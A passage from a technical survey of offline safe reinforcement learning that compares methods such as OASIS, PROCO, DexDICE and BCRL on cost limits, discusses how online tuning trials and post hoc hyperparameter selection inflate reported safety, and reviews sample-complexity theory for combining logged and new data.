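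SDGD stays within the limit of 10 on 36 of the 38 tasks. The next best adaptive method, CAPS, does so on 21. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) describe CAPS in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It trains several policies with different trade-offs between reward and cost, and in each state picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to meet the limit. The comparison omits BC-Safe and B2R, the two methods that did best on safety under the DSRL protocol, so it is unclear how much of SDGD's advantage would remain against them.

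The evidence that SDGD adapts is narrower than the headline result. Chen and colleagues ran one trained model at limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. Its cost stayed below each limit, and its reward rose as the limit loosened. But every DSRL dataset has a maximum recorded cost of at least 40, so all three limits fall within the range of recorded costs. In a second test, the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode, and SDGD again stayed within it. A falling limit would be harder, because the policy may already be in a state that was acceptable only under the looser limit, such as travelling at high speed.

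*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests cost limits above the highest cost in the log. It compares CDT with behaviour cloning that receives the cost limit as an extra input. At these limits, the cloned policy's cost rose sharply on one task and its reward fell on others, while CDT's cost levelled off below the limit. Limits above the logged range are easier to meet than limits below it, because a policy that never exceeds the highest logged cost meets them automatically. Limits near the bottom of the range leave fewer examples to learn from. *SaFormer* (2023) met 11 of 12 limits inside the logged range but missed a strict one on its smallest dataset.

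An average over seen and unseen limits can hide such failures. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this by also reporting reward and violations for the unseen limits alone. Separate results would also help evaluate newer single-policy methods, such as the one in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which combines a CDT-like model with a Lagrangian-style cost penalty.

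### Logs with few safe examples

Tempting logs are especially hard for methods that stay close to the behaviour policy. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) first tried giving safe, rewarding trajectories more weight in training. This worked when the log covered the full range of behaviour, but not on tempting logs, which had too few such trajectories.

OASIS instead generates a new dataset. It trains a diffusion model on short sequences of logged states, labelled with their reward and cost, and then generates new sequences conditioned on low cost and high reward. A second model infers which action would lead from each state to the next, and two more estimate the reward and cost of each step. BCQ-Lag then trains a policy on the synthetic data.

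Yao and colleagues tested this on six BulletSafetyGym tasks with tempting logs, a cost limit of 20 and three seeds. When trained on the original logs, BCQ-Lag had costs between 1.96 and 5.19 times the limit, while OASIS averaged below the limit on all six tasks. CDT stayed within the limit only on CarRun, although it did so on four of the same six tasks in the DSRL results with full logs. On DroneRun, its cost was 7.56 times the limit, but only 0.79 times in DSRL. The DSRL figures average over three limits, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap this large suggests that CDT's robustness to thin data does not extend to skewed data.

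OASIS is less reliable than its average costs suggest. On CarCircle the mean cost is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59 over the three seeds, so at least one training run must have exceeded the limit. The same is true of DroneRun. Yao and colleagues describe the method as robust to the number of denoising steps. Its reward changes little, but its cost on BallRun was 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 with 10, 20 and 40 steps.

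The OASIS paper reports that its method can learn a good policy from a synthetic dataset less than 2% of the usual size. The baselines trained on small random samples of the original log, whereas OASIS trained on the output of a generator that had already learned from logged data. The result is therefore better evidence for training on a small, well-chosen dataset than for collecting less data.

Synthetic data also cannot correct a mistake that comes from the log. If none of the ten logged uses of B incurred a cost, the learned cost model will assign zero cost to every synthetic use of B. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy can exceed the limit, but it assumes that the generated data is close to what the best policy would produce. With γ = 0.99, each 0.01 of total error in the bound lets the discounted cost rise by up to twice the largest single-step cost.

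### Logs with no violations

The opposite problem arises when a log contains no violations at all. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* tests this by removing all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks. Its method, PROCO, adds the missing information from a written description of the constraint:

1. A large language model turns the description into a cost function. Its instructions are to be cautious and also mark states near the unsafe ones.
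2. The researchers check this function against 100 unsafe samples per task, which they kept for the purpose. It has to flag all of them, and only an acceptable share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model tries again with feedback.
3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state. The policy runs for a few steps inside these models, starting from logged states, and PROCO keeps the imagined trajectories that contain a violation.
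4. A critic learns from both kinds of data whether a violation is still avoidable. It uses the update Q(s, a) ← (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′)), where h is positive in unsafe states and negative otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. For imagined data, PROCO uses the most pessimistic of the predicted next states. Taking a maximum instead of a sum means that one unavoidable violation is enough to mark a state as doomed.

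An existing offline method then uses this critic. The paper tests three such methods: CAPS, FISOR and LSPC. The last two are designed to avoid all violations. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is at most 10, and normalised cost is that average divided by 10.

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Normalised cost | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
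| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

Plain behaviour cloning failed on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of about 44 per episode, even though every step it imitated was safe. This is probably because deleting a collision from the log leaves in the steps that led to it. A car speeding towards a wall has not yet incurred a cost, but it may no longer be able to stop. CCAC passed three tasks, with zero reward on one and negative reward on the other two.

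PROCO's safety comes with much lower reward. With FISOR as the base method, normalised reward is below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so some of these policies may be safe mainly because they do very little. The method also still relies on some examples of violations in this experiment, because it uses the 100 unsafe samples to check the cost function, and the policies were less safe without these checks. On the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict, longer imagined trajectories also made the policies less safe.

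The paper then restores 10%, 20%, 50% and finally all of the unsafe data. PROCO is much safer than FISOR alone when unsafe data is scarce. With all of it restored, PROCO is still safer but earns somewhat less reward.

### When the environment itself changes

In all of these experiments, the test simulator works the same way as the one that produced the log. Liu and colleagues mention that future metrics could cover environmental changes.

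A policy that visits new states in an unchanged environment has too little data about them, and more of the same kind of data would help. If the environment changes, the old data can be wrong. Suppose the two-setting machine's log contains 1,000 uses of B, 200 of which incurred a cost. The estimated cost rate is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.013. A cautious learner that adds two standard errors would assume a rate of 0.225. If the true rate has since drifted to 0.4, as in the earlier example, that margin is far too small, and more old data would shrink it further.

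Adding a little new data may not solve the problem either. If 100 new uses of B incur 40 costs, the pooled estimate is still only 0.218. With a limit of 5, the learner would use B in 23% of the steps and incur a true cost of about 9. From the 100 new uses alone, the learner would estimate 0.4 and find the correct policy, which uses B in one step out of eight.

How much of the log remains useful depends on what changed. If a site lowers its speed limit, the recorded movements are still accurate and an engineer can recompute the costs, much as PROCO relabels its logs with a new cost function. If the brakes wear out, the recorded next states no longer match how the vehicle moves, and recomputing costs will not fix them. PROCO's strongest guarantee assumes that the environment's true behaviour is always among its models' predictions. After the brakes wear out, all the models could make the same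 outdated prediction, so measuring the disagreement between them would not reveal the error.

To test this, one could train a policy on the original log and run it in the simulator before and after changing, say, friction or motor strength. Comparing it with a second policy, trained on a log from the altered simulator, would show how much of any drop in performance was avoidable.

### Data that the policy did not choose

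The experiments above can support a claim that a method is robust to a particular change, such as a smaller dataset or a stricter cost limit. They cannot show that it would learn well or safely from new data, because the experimenter chose the data in these experiments and the policy had no influence on it.

The thinning filter comes closest to such a claim, since it shows how a method improves with more data. On the two-setting machine, doubling the original log of 1,000 steps would add about ten more uses of B, regardless of the learner's policy. If the learner collected the data itself, the number of new uses would depend on its policy. A learner that wrongly estimated B to have zero cost would use it and soon correct the error. If it instead estimated B to be too dangerous, it would only use A and would have no new data on B even after a thousand episodes.

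## Online trials used to choose and tune offline policies

Most offline methods have hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the size of a safety margin or the weight on staying close to the log. Researchers often choose them by training one policy for each candidate value, running all the policies in the simulator and keeping the best. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) argues that many offline learning papers work this way and rarely state how many episodes the tuning used. A published score then reflects the amount of tuning as well as the quality of the algorithm.

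In a simulator, these trials only use computing time, but on a real system they also incur safety costs. Suppose a candidate policy for the two-setting machine uses B in 30 of every 100 steps, so its expected cost is 6 per episode, above the limit of 5. The cost per episode has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so an engineer needs about 20 episodes before the excess is twice the standard error. Rejecting this policy therefore incurs a total cost of about 120.

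Jackson and colleagues distinguish four settings by how they use new episodes. In the first, zero-shot offline learning, the user trains one policy and deploys it without any trial. In the second, the user trains several policies and tries them out before deployment. In the third, the user deploys one of several trained policies and then switches between them based on their results. In the fourth, offline-to-online learning, the policy itself keeps training. They say that much of the work described as offline belongs to the second setting.

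### Rankings that depend on the number of trials

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, whose preprint dates from 2021, propose reporting a method's performance as a function of its online evaluation budget B, the number of trained policies that the user can afford to run. They assume that the user picks B policies at random from the N trained ones, runs them and keeps the best. If the N scores in increasing order are V₁ to V_N, the expected score of the policy kept is:

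expected best of B = Σᵢ Vᵢ · [(i/N)ᴮ − ((i − 1)/N)ᴮ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that the best of B random picks is the policy with the i-th lowest score. The calculation reuses the scores from an ordinary hyperparameter search, so it needs no extra training or episodes.

Rankings can reverse because some methods' results vary more between settings than others'. Suppose one method scores 60 with every setting, while another scores 100 with one setting in ten and 40 with the rest. After B trials, the second method's expected best score is 100 − 60 × 0.9ᴮ, which is 46 after one trial and first exceeds 60 after four.

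Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found such reversals in published results from NeoRL, another offline benchmark. The scores below are for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log, CRR imitates the logged actions that its critic rates highly, and BREMEN is a model-based method from Matsushima and colleagues.

| Method | 1 policy tried | 3 | 4 | 8 | All settings (number) |
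|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1794 | 2179 | – | – | 2179 (3) |
| CQL | 1773 | 2072 | 2161 | 2391 | 2832 (30) |
| CRR | 1013 | 1477 | 1545 | 1636 | 1668 (12) |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1318 | 1439 | 1691 | 1795 (12) |

Behaviour cloning is slightly better than CQL with up to four trials, but CQL is far ahead in the last column. The order of CRR and BREMEN reverses between four and eight trials. Reporting only the last column would hide these changes. That column is also unfair to behaviour cloning, which had three settings to choose from while CQL had 30.

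Kurenkov and Kolesnikov removed that imbalance in their own experiments in energy management, finance and industrial control by using the same number of settings for each method. When only a few policies could be tried, behaviour cloning was again competitive with CQL and with TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to its objective. This may partly explain why BC-Safe does so well on DSRL, though Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's experiments had no cost limit.

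A cost limit makes a small budget of online trials more restrictive. If only one setting in five produces a safe policy, three trials have a 49% chance of including one. On average, the user would run four unsafe policies before finding a safe one.

Online trials also take more episodes than the budget suggests. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged each score in their own experiments over 100 episodes and three seeds, so trying one policy takes at least 100 episodes. Few operators could run that many on a physical machine.

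### The Clean Slate procedure

Jackson and colleagues count individual episodes instead. They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same across datasets. Otherwise, researchers could choose a different range for every task and in effect test a different method each time. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the algorithm and its hyperparameter ranges.
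2. Draw random settings from those ranges and train a policy with each. Jackson and colleagues train 20 policies per method and dataset.
3. Run every policy for a large number of episodes and store the score of each episode. A policy's average over all these episodes serves as its true performance.
4. Pick eight of the 20 policies at random and simulate a user who must choose between them without knowing their true performance. An upper confidence bound (UCB) bandit decides which policy to try next. It picks the one with the highest average so far plus a bonus, which is larger for policies with few trials. Each trial reveals a single stored episode score.
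5. After each trial, find the policy that the bandit currently estimates to be best, and record its true performance.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random subsets, 500 times in their experiments. The average gives a curve of performance against episodes spent on tuning, with a confidence interval.

The procedure uses many more episodes than the budgets it simulates, because step 3 has to measure all 20 policies accurately. It therefore suits researchers who have a simulator and want to predict how much tuning a method will need elsewhere.

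Jackson and colleagues applied it to ten established algorithms on nine datasets covering simulated walking, hand manipulation, kitchen tasks and mazes. None did well on all nine. The two strongest were ReBRAC and implicit Q-learning (IQL). ReBRAC penalises departures from the logged actions in both its policy and its critic, and IQL is the algorithm LexiSafe builds on. ReBRAC came first at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did so on four.

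On datasets outside simulated walking, the three model-based algorithms MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning at any budget. Their designers originally tested them only on walking tasks, so Jackson and colleagues suspect that the hyperparameter ranges were overfitted to those tasks. The algorithms' standard implementations also include the environment's own rule for when an episode ends, which is help from the simulator that a count of episodes would not show. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule for comparability but advise others to drop it.

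More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Among the ReBRAC policies for one Hopper dataset, Jackson and colleagues found a group, which they call distractor policies, with mediocre average scores but higher best scores than the policies that were better on average. Suppose a bandit is choosing between one good policy that always scores 90 and seven distractors that each score 100 in 30% of episodes and 50 in the rest. After one trial each of the good policy and one distractor, the distractor has a 30% chance of leading. After one trial of each of the eight policies, there is a 92% chance that some distractor leads. Repeated trials correct this, but a user limited to eight episodes would probably deploy a policy that averages only 65.

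The same thing can happen with cost, because a policy with rare but large costs will usually show none in a single trial. If it also earns a high reward, a bandit is likely to choose it over a safer policy. The Clean Slate experiments measure only reward, so they don't show how often this happens. Extending the procedure to safe learning would be simple, since step 3 could store each episode's cost next to its reward. The simulated user could then choose the policy with the highest reward among those that appear to meet the limit, and the curve could show the total cost incurred during tuning.

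Having more hyperparameters to search does not necessarily make tuning slower. Jackson and colleagues combined ReBRAC's value-based objective with IQL's way of weighting logged actions to create TD3-AWR, which has more hyperparameters than ReBRAC. But it did better than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets, and worse at every budget on only one. On some datasets, it was ahead after very few trials.

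### Fixed and tuned results in safe offline learning

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) report both a fixed and a tuned version of the same method. DexDICE learns from demonstrations without reward or cost labels. It receives ten safe trajectories, ten high-reward trajectories that may be unsafe, and the rest of the log unlabelled. A classifier learns to recognise state–action pairs that resemble the safe demonstrations, and DexDICE imitates the high-reward behaviour as closely as it can while keeping to those pairs.

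The hyperparameter κ is the fraction of demonstrated safe pairs that the classifier may reject, so a larger κ gives a smaller and more cautious region. Seo and colleagues use κ = 0.01 on every task for their main result and evaluate the last policy of each training run. On their version of the 38 DSRL tasks, DexDICE stays within the cost limit on 31.

The appendix adds a result with the best of six values of κ for each task, "selected post hoc using evaluation return and cost". The selection rule takes the value with the highest reward among those that met the limit or, if none did, the highest reward overall. With this choice, DexDICE is within the limit on 36 tasks. The difference changes its place in a comparison with methods that had access to the true costs. FISOR meets the limit on 34 tasks and its imitation-learning variant on 35, so DexDICE is behind both with the fixed κ and ahead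 of both with the tuned one. (Both FISOR versions pay for their safety with lower reward on many tasks.)

Seo and colleagues clearly label the tuned result and keep it out of their main comparison, but their table comparing DexDICE with FISOR and other methods from related settings shows only the tuned version. Someone reading that table alone would learn only from its caption that DexDICE used evaluation episodes to choose κ.

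Tuning on a real system would take 1,500 episodes per task if each of the six values were evaluated like the main result, with 50 episodes for each of five seeds. On one MetaDrive task, the default κ gives a cost of 1.76 times the limit. With a limit of 20, its 250 evaluation episodes alone would incur a total cost of about 8,800, from events such as collisions and leaving the road.

Using the same episodes to choose a setting and to report its cost also makes the result look safer than it is. Suppose all six settings had a true cost of 1.1 times the limit, and each measurement had a standard error of 0.15 times the limit. A single setting would appear safe 25% of the time, but at least one of the six would appear safe 83% of the time if the errors were independent. In the DexDICE results, tuning brings five tasks within the limit, but on three of them the measured cost is less than one standard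 error below it, so some of these results may be due to chance. Running the chosen policies on new episodes would remove this bias.

DexDICE's theory does not provide a value of κ that would make the trials unnecessary. Its safety guarantee requires κ to exceed √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) plus an unknown quantity that depends on the data, where n is the number of safe state–action pairs and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps each and δ = 0.05, the square root alone is about 0.0136, so the default κ of 0.01 is too small. The guarantee also covers an idealised policy rather than the one the implementation produces.

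Choosing which stage of training to report can also hide online trials. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) compare their method, BCRL, with several others, including LSPC, on all 38 DSRL tasks. They ran LSPC themselves, and its final policies exceed the cost limit on 18 tasks. A separate comparison in the appendix uses the best policy that LSPC obtained.

Anyone can choose the final policy without seeing a score, but finding the best one requires comparing policies. If that comparison uses the simulator, its episodes should count toward the tuning budget. Reporting only the final policy could be too harsh on a method whose quality fluctuates during training, because a user with a few spare episodes could avoid its worst policies. The fairest comparison would give every method the same number of episodes for choosing a checkpoint, a policy saved during training.

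BCRL has two versions, and the main results use one for MetaDrive and the other for the remaining 29 tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar explain this choice by whether the environment is random, but choosing the version by its test score could have produced the same split. They report results for both, and the version used for MetaDrive also stays within the limit on the other 29 tasks, so the headline result of 38 safe tasks does not depend on the choice. Its average reward on those tasks is slightly lower, 0.36 instead of 0.38 in Safety Gym and 0.52 instead of 0.58 in BulletSafetyGym.

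### Estimating performance without running the policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform using only data collected by another policy. If it were accurate, engineers could choose hyperparameters without online trials.

Importance sampling does this by reweighting logged episodes. For each episode, it multiplies together the ratios between the new policy's probability of each logged action and the behaviour policy's:

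w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / πβ(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimated cost is the average of w times the episode's total cost, so episodes that the new policy would often produce count for more. The estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and that policy has some chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

Its variance can still be enormous. Suppose the behaviour policy for the two-setting machine used B with probability 1% at each step. If the new policy uses B with probability 2%, the average squared weight over a 100-step episode is about 2.7, so 270 logged episodes give roughly as precise an estimate as 100 episodes of the new policy. For the best policy, which uses B 25% of the time, the average squared weight is about 10⁸³, which is too large for any log to compensate for.

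This machine has only one state, so an engineer could weight each step separately instead of multiplying the ratios. The estimated cost per episode would then be 2.5 times the number of costs recorded from B in the log of 1,000 steps. This estimate is correct on average, but it is still zero for the 11% of logs that contain no cost from B, because better weighting cannot supply missing observations.

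Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying probabilities. It trains a cost critic with the same update as in the first section, but holds the policy fixed. The engineer repeats this update until the estimates settle, then averages Qc over the starting states and the policy's actions there. Because the policy is fixed, it cannot move towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But if the engineer runs FQE on many policies and picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, that choice can again favour a policy whose cost FQE has underestimated.

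FQE also has to extrapolate when the policy takes actions unlike those in the log. If the log contains speeds of up to 50 km/h and the new policy drives at 70, the critic's estimate of the cost at 70 is an extrapolation. FQE then uses that estimate as a target for earlier steps, which can spread the error through the whole episode. The estimates are therefore least reliable for policies that depart furthest from the log, which are the ones an engineer would most want to check.

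Keeping part of the log for evaluation helps somewhat. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov split the log into training and validation trajectories before choosing policies. If each half of the machine's log contains five uses of B, there is a 33% chance that the training half contains no cost from B and the learner learns to always use B. The validation half would then have a 67% chance of containing at least one cost, so an engineer would catch two thirds of these mistakes without running the policy. However, the learner would have only half as much data to train on.

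Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also compared rules for deciding offline which policies to run online. With small online budgets, picking policies at random could be competitive with these rules. They measured regret in reward, which depends on whether the chosen policies include a good one. A rule can therefore do well even if it overestimates every policy's reward by the same amount. A cost estimate also has to be on the same side of the limit as the true cost, which regret in reward does not measure.

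Wu, Gao and their colleagues found that critics underestimated cost, but those critics were evaluating policies that were still learning, so FQE on a fixed policy might do better. One could test this directly by using FQE to estimate the costs of many finished policies and comparing the estimates with the true costs, reporting the results separately for policies close to the cost limit.

BCRL partly avoids having to estimate the final policy's cost. It learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action and allows an action only if that cost fits within the remaining budget. On the two-setting machine, ignoring discounting, each use of B would reduce a budget of 5 by its expected cost of 0.2, whether or not a cost occurred, so the policy could use B 25 times, which is the optimum. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy restricted in this way meets the limit if the lowest achievable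 costs are exact. But if the log shows no cost from B, BCRL learns a cost of zero for B and the policy can use it all the time.

All of these methods estimate performance in the environment that produced the log. If the cost rate of B has since doubled, as in the earlier example, importance sampling and FQE would both still rate the outdated policy as acceptable, and testing on a held-out part of the same log would give the same result. Twenty new uses of B would help reveal the change, since they would incur about eight costs instead of the four expected from the old log.

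## What theory says about adding new data to old

Theorists measure how much new trials can add to a log by studying how the number of episodes a method needs depends on how well the log covers a good policy.

### The coverage coefficient

Write f_π(s, a) for how often a policy π visits state s and takes action a there, and f_log(s, a) for how often the same pair appears in the log. The coverage coefficient of π is the largest ratio between the two:

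C = max over (s, a) of f_π(s, a) / f_log(s, a)

A policy that always uses setting B, which makes up 1% of the log, has a coefficient of 1 / 0.01 = 100. The best policy for the two-setting machine uses B in a quarter of the steps, so its coefficient is 0.25 / 0.01 = 25. If a log never contains B, the coefficient is infinite for every policy that uses it.

A larger coefficient C loosens the error bound. In n logged episodes, a pair appears roughly n · f_log times, so the error in its estimated value is about 1/√(n · f_log). The new policy uses the pair with frequency f_π, so the pair adds f_π/√(n · f_log), which is at most √(C · f_π / n), to the total error. Total error therefore grows with √(C/n), and reducing it to ε takes a number of episodes proportional to C/ε². On the machine, 100 logged episodes contain as much information about B as one episode that uses B throughout.

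Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, prove a bound of this kind for problems with S states, M actions and H steps per episode. Their offline algorithm finds a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best after about

H³ S C* / ε² episodes,

where C* is the coefficient of the best policy. (This and the later bounds leave out constants and logarithms.) The algorithm subtracts a margin from the estimated value of each action, and the margin is larger for actions with fewer logged uses. Because of this pessimism, the log only has to cover the best policy, not every policy the learner might consider.

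The formula applies to very precise learning, because a second term in the bound is larger unless ε is below H⁻²·⁵. For 100-step episodes, that threshold is 0.00001, while the total reward can be as high as 100.

### When a combination needs fewer episodes

Xie and colleagues then let the learner run any policy it likes, including a known reference policy whose coverage coefficient is C*. They prove that when C* is at least 2, no method can guarantee success on every such problem with fewer than about

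H³ S min(C*, M) / ε² episodes.

An online learner that ignores the reference policy needs about H³ S M / ε². In the worst case, the learner can do no better than to collect data with the reference policy and learn offline if C* is below the number of actions, and to explore from scratch otherwise. Without the cost limit, the best policy for the machine always uses B. With C* = 100 and two actions, exploring from scratch has a bound 50 times lower than learning offline from the reference policy's data.

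The proof uses problems in which the reference policy picks at random among K actions, one of which is the best. Knowing this, the learner can rule out every action outside the K, but it still has to try each of the K.

Old logs can still be useful despite this result. The result counts every episode equally, including those that the reference policy collects, but a log that already exists requires no new episodes. Running a trusted reference policy is also usually safer than exploring.

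Combining the two can help when the reference policy covers only part of the task. Suppose it covers the best policy well for the first h steps, with coefficient C, but not afterwards. The HOOVI algorithm from Xie and colleagues follows the reference policy for h steps and explores from there. It then learns the early steps offline from further data that the reference policy collects. It needs about

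[H² h S C + (H − h)³ S M C²] / ε² episodes.

With 100 steps, 50 actions, C = 2 and good coverage of the first 90 steps, this is 25 times fewer than exploring from scratch requires.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, allow the gaps to be anywhere. Let σ be the fraction of the best policy's steps that the learner treats as uncovered, and C*(σ) the coverage coefficient for the rest. Their method needs about

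H³ S C*(σ) / ε² episodes in total, of which at least H³ S M · min(Hσ, 1) / ε² must be new.

It has three stages:

1. Collect new episodes to estimate how often any given policy would visit each state and action, and make the same estimate for the log.
2. Run one policy that imitates the log and another that visits what the log misses.
3. Train a pessimistic offline algorithm on the new episodes and half of the log. (The other half has already served for the estimates in the first stage.)

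If the log misses anything the best policy needs, this method still has a guarantee, but purely offline learning does not. When the gaps are small, it also needs fewer episodes than purely online learning, about 15% as many with σ = 0.001, 100 steps, 20 actions and C*(σ) close to 1. But once σ reaches 1/H, or one uncovered step per episode, it needs at least as many new episodes as learning from scratch.

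The theorem also requires a minimum amount of data, which can be very large. The first stage drops rare pairs from its estimate of the log, and the threshold for dropping them contains the term H⁴S⁴M⁴/N, where N is the number of new episodes spent on each step. For the two-setting machine, H⁴S⁴M⁴ is already 1.6 billion.

These bounds require counting individual states, which is impossible when the states are camera images. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the learner picks its value function from a set of candidates. The set must contain the correct function, and applying the standard value update to any candidate must give a function that is also in the set. The paper's algorithm, Hy-Q, repeatedly collects data with its current policy and refits the value function to the log and all the new data. The log must be at least as large as the new data so that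 the value function still fits the log after later updates. Hy-Q keeps training on the log, unlike a warm start that trains only on new data after the first phase.

Hy-Q needs about

C² V² H³ b · log(F/δ) / ε² samples, old and new combined.

V is the largest possible total reward, F the number of candidate functions and δ the allowed probability of failure. The rank b measures how complex the environment is for those candidates. C compares the candidates' errors along the best policy with their errors on the log. C can be finite even when the ratio of frequencies is infinite, because a value function can generalise between similar actions.

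The proof considers two cases. If the value function is accurate both on the log and on the states its own policy visits, that policy is at least as good as any policy the log covers. If it is inaccurate on the states its policy visits, some of those states are unfamiliar, and the next update trains the value function on them.

Song and colleagues give an example in which offline learning fails. From a starting state, one action leads to state X, where every action earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to state Y, where only one of two actions earns it. The log covers X but not Y. Both states have the same value under the best policy, so an offline learner may choose Y and then take the wrong action. With new data from Y, the learner quickly corrects this. Hy-Q's main advantage, however, is computational, since it needs only least-squares regression. Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid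 Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, list Hy-Q among the methods that do not improve on the best possible purely online or offline bounds.

Tan and colleagues obtain such an improvement for linear models, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of p known features. Like *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024), they split the states and actions into a part that the log covers well and a part that needs exploration. Let c be a coverage coefficient for the first part, q the number of feature dimensions in the second, and N_old and N_new the numbers of old and new episodes. They propose two algorithms:

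- RAPPEL explores first, without regard to reward, and then learns offline from all the data. Its final error is at most about √(c p H⁴/N_old) + √(q p H⁴/N_new).
- HYRULE starts an online algorithm from estimates based on the log. Its regret, the total reward lost while learning, is at most about √(c² p H³ N_new²/N_old) + √(q p H³ N_new).

The corresponding online bound on regret is √(p² H³ N_new). If the log is much larger than the new data and leaves 6 of 60 dimensions uncovered, HYRULE's bound is about a third as large. But HYRULE's guarantee requires each dataset to have at least about p¹³H¹⁴ episodes, which is 8 × 10¹⁷ even with only two features and ten steps. RAPPEL's bound is never worse than the best offline one and improves as new episodes cover what the log missed.

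All of these results also assume that the log and the new data come from the same environment. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) drops this assumption. It compares its bound with a 2022 bound by Chen and colleagues, in which a mismatch between the old and new environments adds a loss proportional to the number of episodes, regardless of the log's quality. The 2026 bound uses the smaller of two expressions, so an uninformative log does less harm.

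### Limiting cost while collecting

None of these hybrid methods limits the cost incurred while collecting new data. RAPPEL and the method from Li and colleagues explore without using reward, so they would run B because the log contains little of it. HYRULE limits lost reward, which on the machine favors using B more.

Putting cost into the reward is not enough either. With the correct multiplier of 5, settings A and B tie, so every policy is optimal for the combined reward r − 5c. An algorithm guaranteed to maximize that reward could still return a policy that always uses B and incurs four times the permitted cost.

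Other work on CMDPs does control violations during learning, but starts without logged data. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks each episode. Over K episodes, its lost reward grows as √K, while its total violation stays below a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. The method requires a cost level that some policy is known to achieve, but the policy itself can be unknown. The bound still allows serious violations in the first few episodes.

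*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also bounds violations during training. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, the number of episodes needed matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, H³SM/ε². If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number also grows with 1/m², where m is how far below the limit the safest policy can stay. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) treats online and offline data as separate settings. *Guardian* (2025) trains a safe learner on a changing mixture of logged and new data, and describes the mismatch between the two as the main theoretical difficulty. None of these works provides a bound that covers combining a log with new data and also limits violations during collection, though one may exist.

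Such a bound would be useful because a log can make exploration safer as well as shorter. If the machine's operator knows only that a step costs at most 1, the first episode can include only five uses of B to keep expected cost within 5. If the log contains ten uses of B with two costs, a 95% upper bound on the cost rate is about 0.51, which allows about ten uses. If the log happened to show no costs in ten uses, the upper bound would still be 0.26. A learner that respected this bound would use B about 19 times, for a true expected cost of about 4, which is within the limit, and the new data would soon correct its estimate.

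*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) proves a guarantee that holds during data collection for a simpler problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among K actions. One action is a trusted default with reward r₀, and safety requires the learner to preserve at least a fraction α of that reward. Over T rounds, the regret is about √(KT), plus K/((1 − α) r₀) if the default is not the best action. The second term is the regret added by the safety requirement, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

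### Improving on a reference policy

Safe policy improvement applies a similar comparison to a whole policy. The learner has a log and the reference policy π_ref that produced it, and has to find a new policy π such that

Pr[ R(π) ≥ R(π_ref) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss the user will tolerate. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known algorithm, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). SPIBB sets a minimum count. If a state–action pair appears in the log no more often than that, the new policy takes the action with the same probability as the reference policy. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

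"Safe" here refers to reward, not to a cost limit. Galesloot and colleagues use minimum counts of 3 and 7 in their experiments, so ten uses of B would be enough for SPIBB to change B's probability. The machine's reference policy earns 101 per episode at a cost of 0.2, while always using B earns 200 at a cost of 20. If the return includes only reward, SPIBB would select the policy that always uses B and satisfy its guarantee.

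The guarantee covers the expected return of the new policy in the environment that produced the log, so it remains valid when the new policy visits different states. Repeated use weakens the guarantee because, if each new policy becomes the next reference policy, expected return may fall by another ζ every round. With a tolerance of 2, ten rounds may lower it by 20. Comparing each candidate with the original policy would prevent this, but later logs may contain progressively less data on how that policy behaves.

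### A shield estimated from the log

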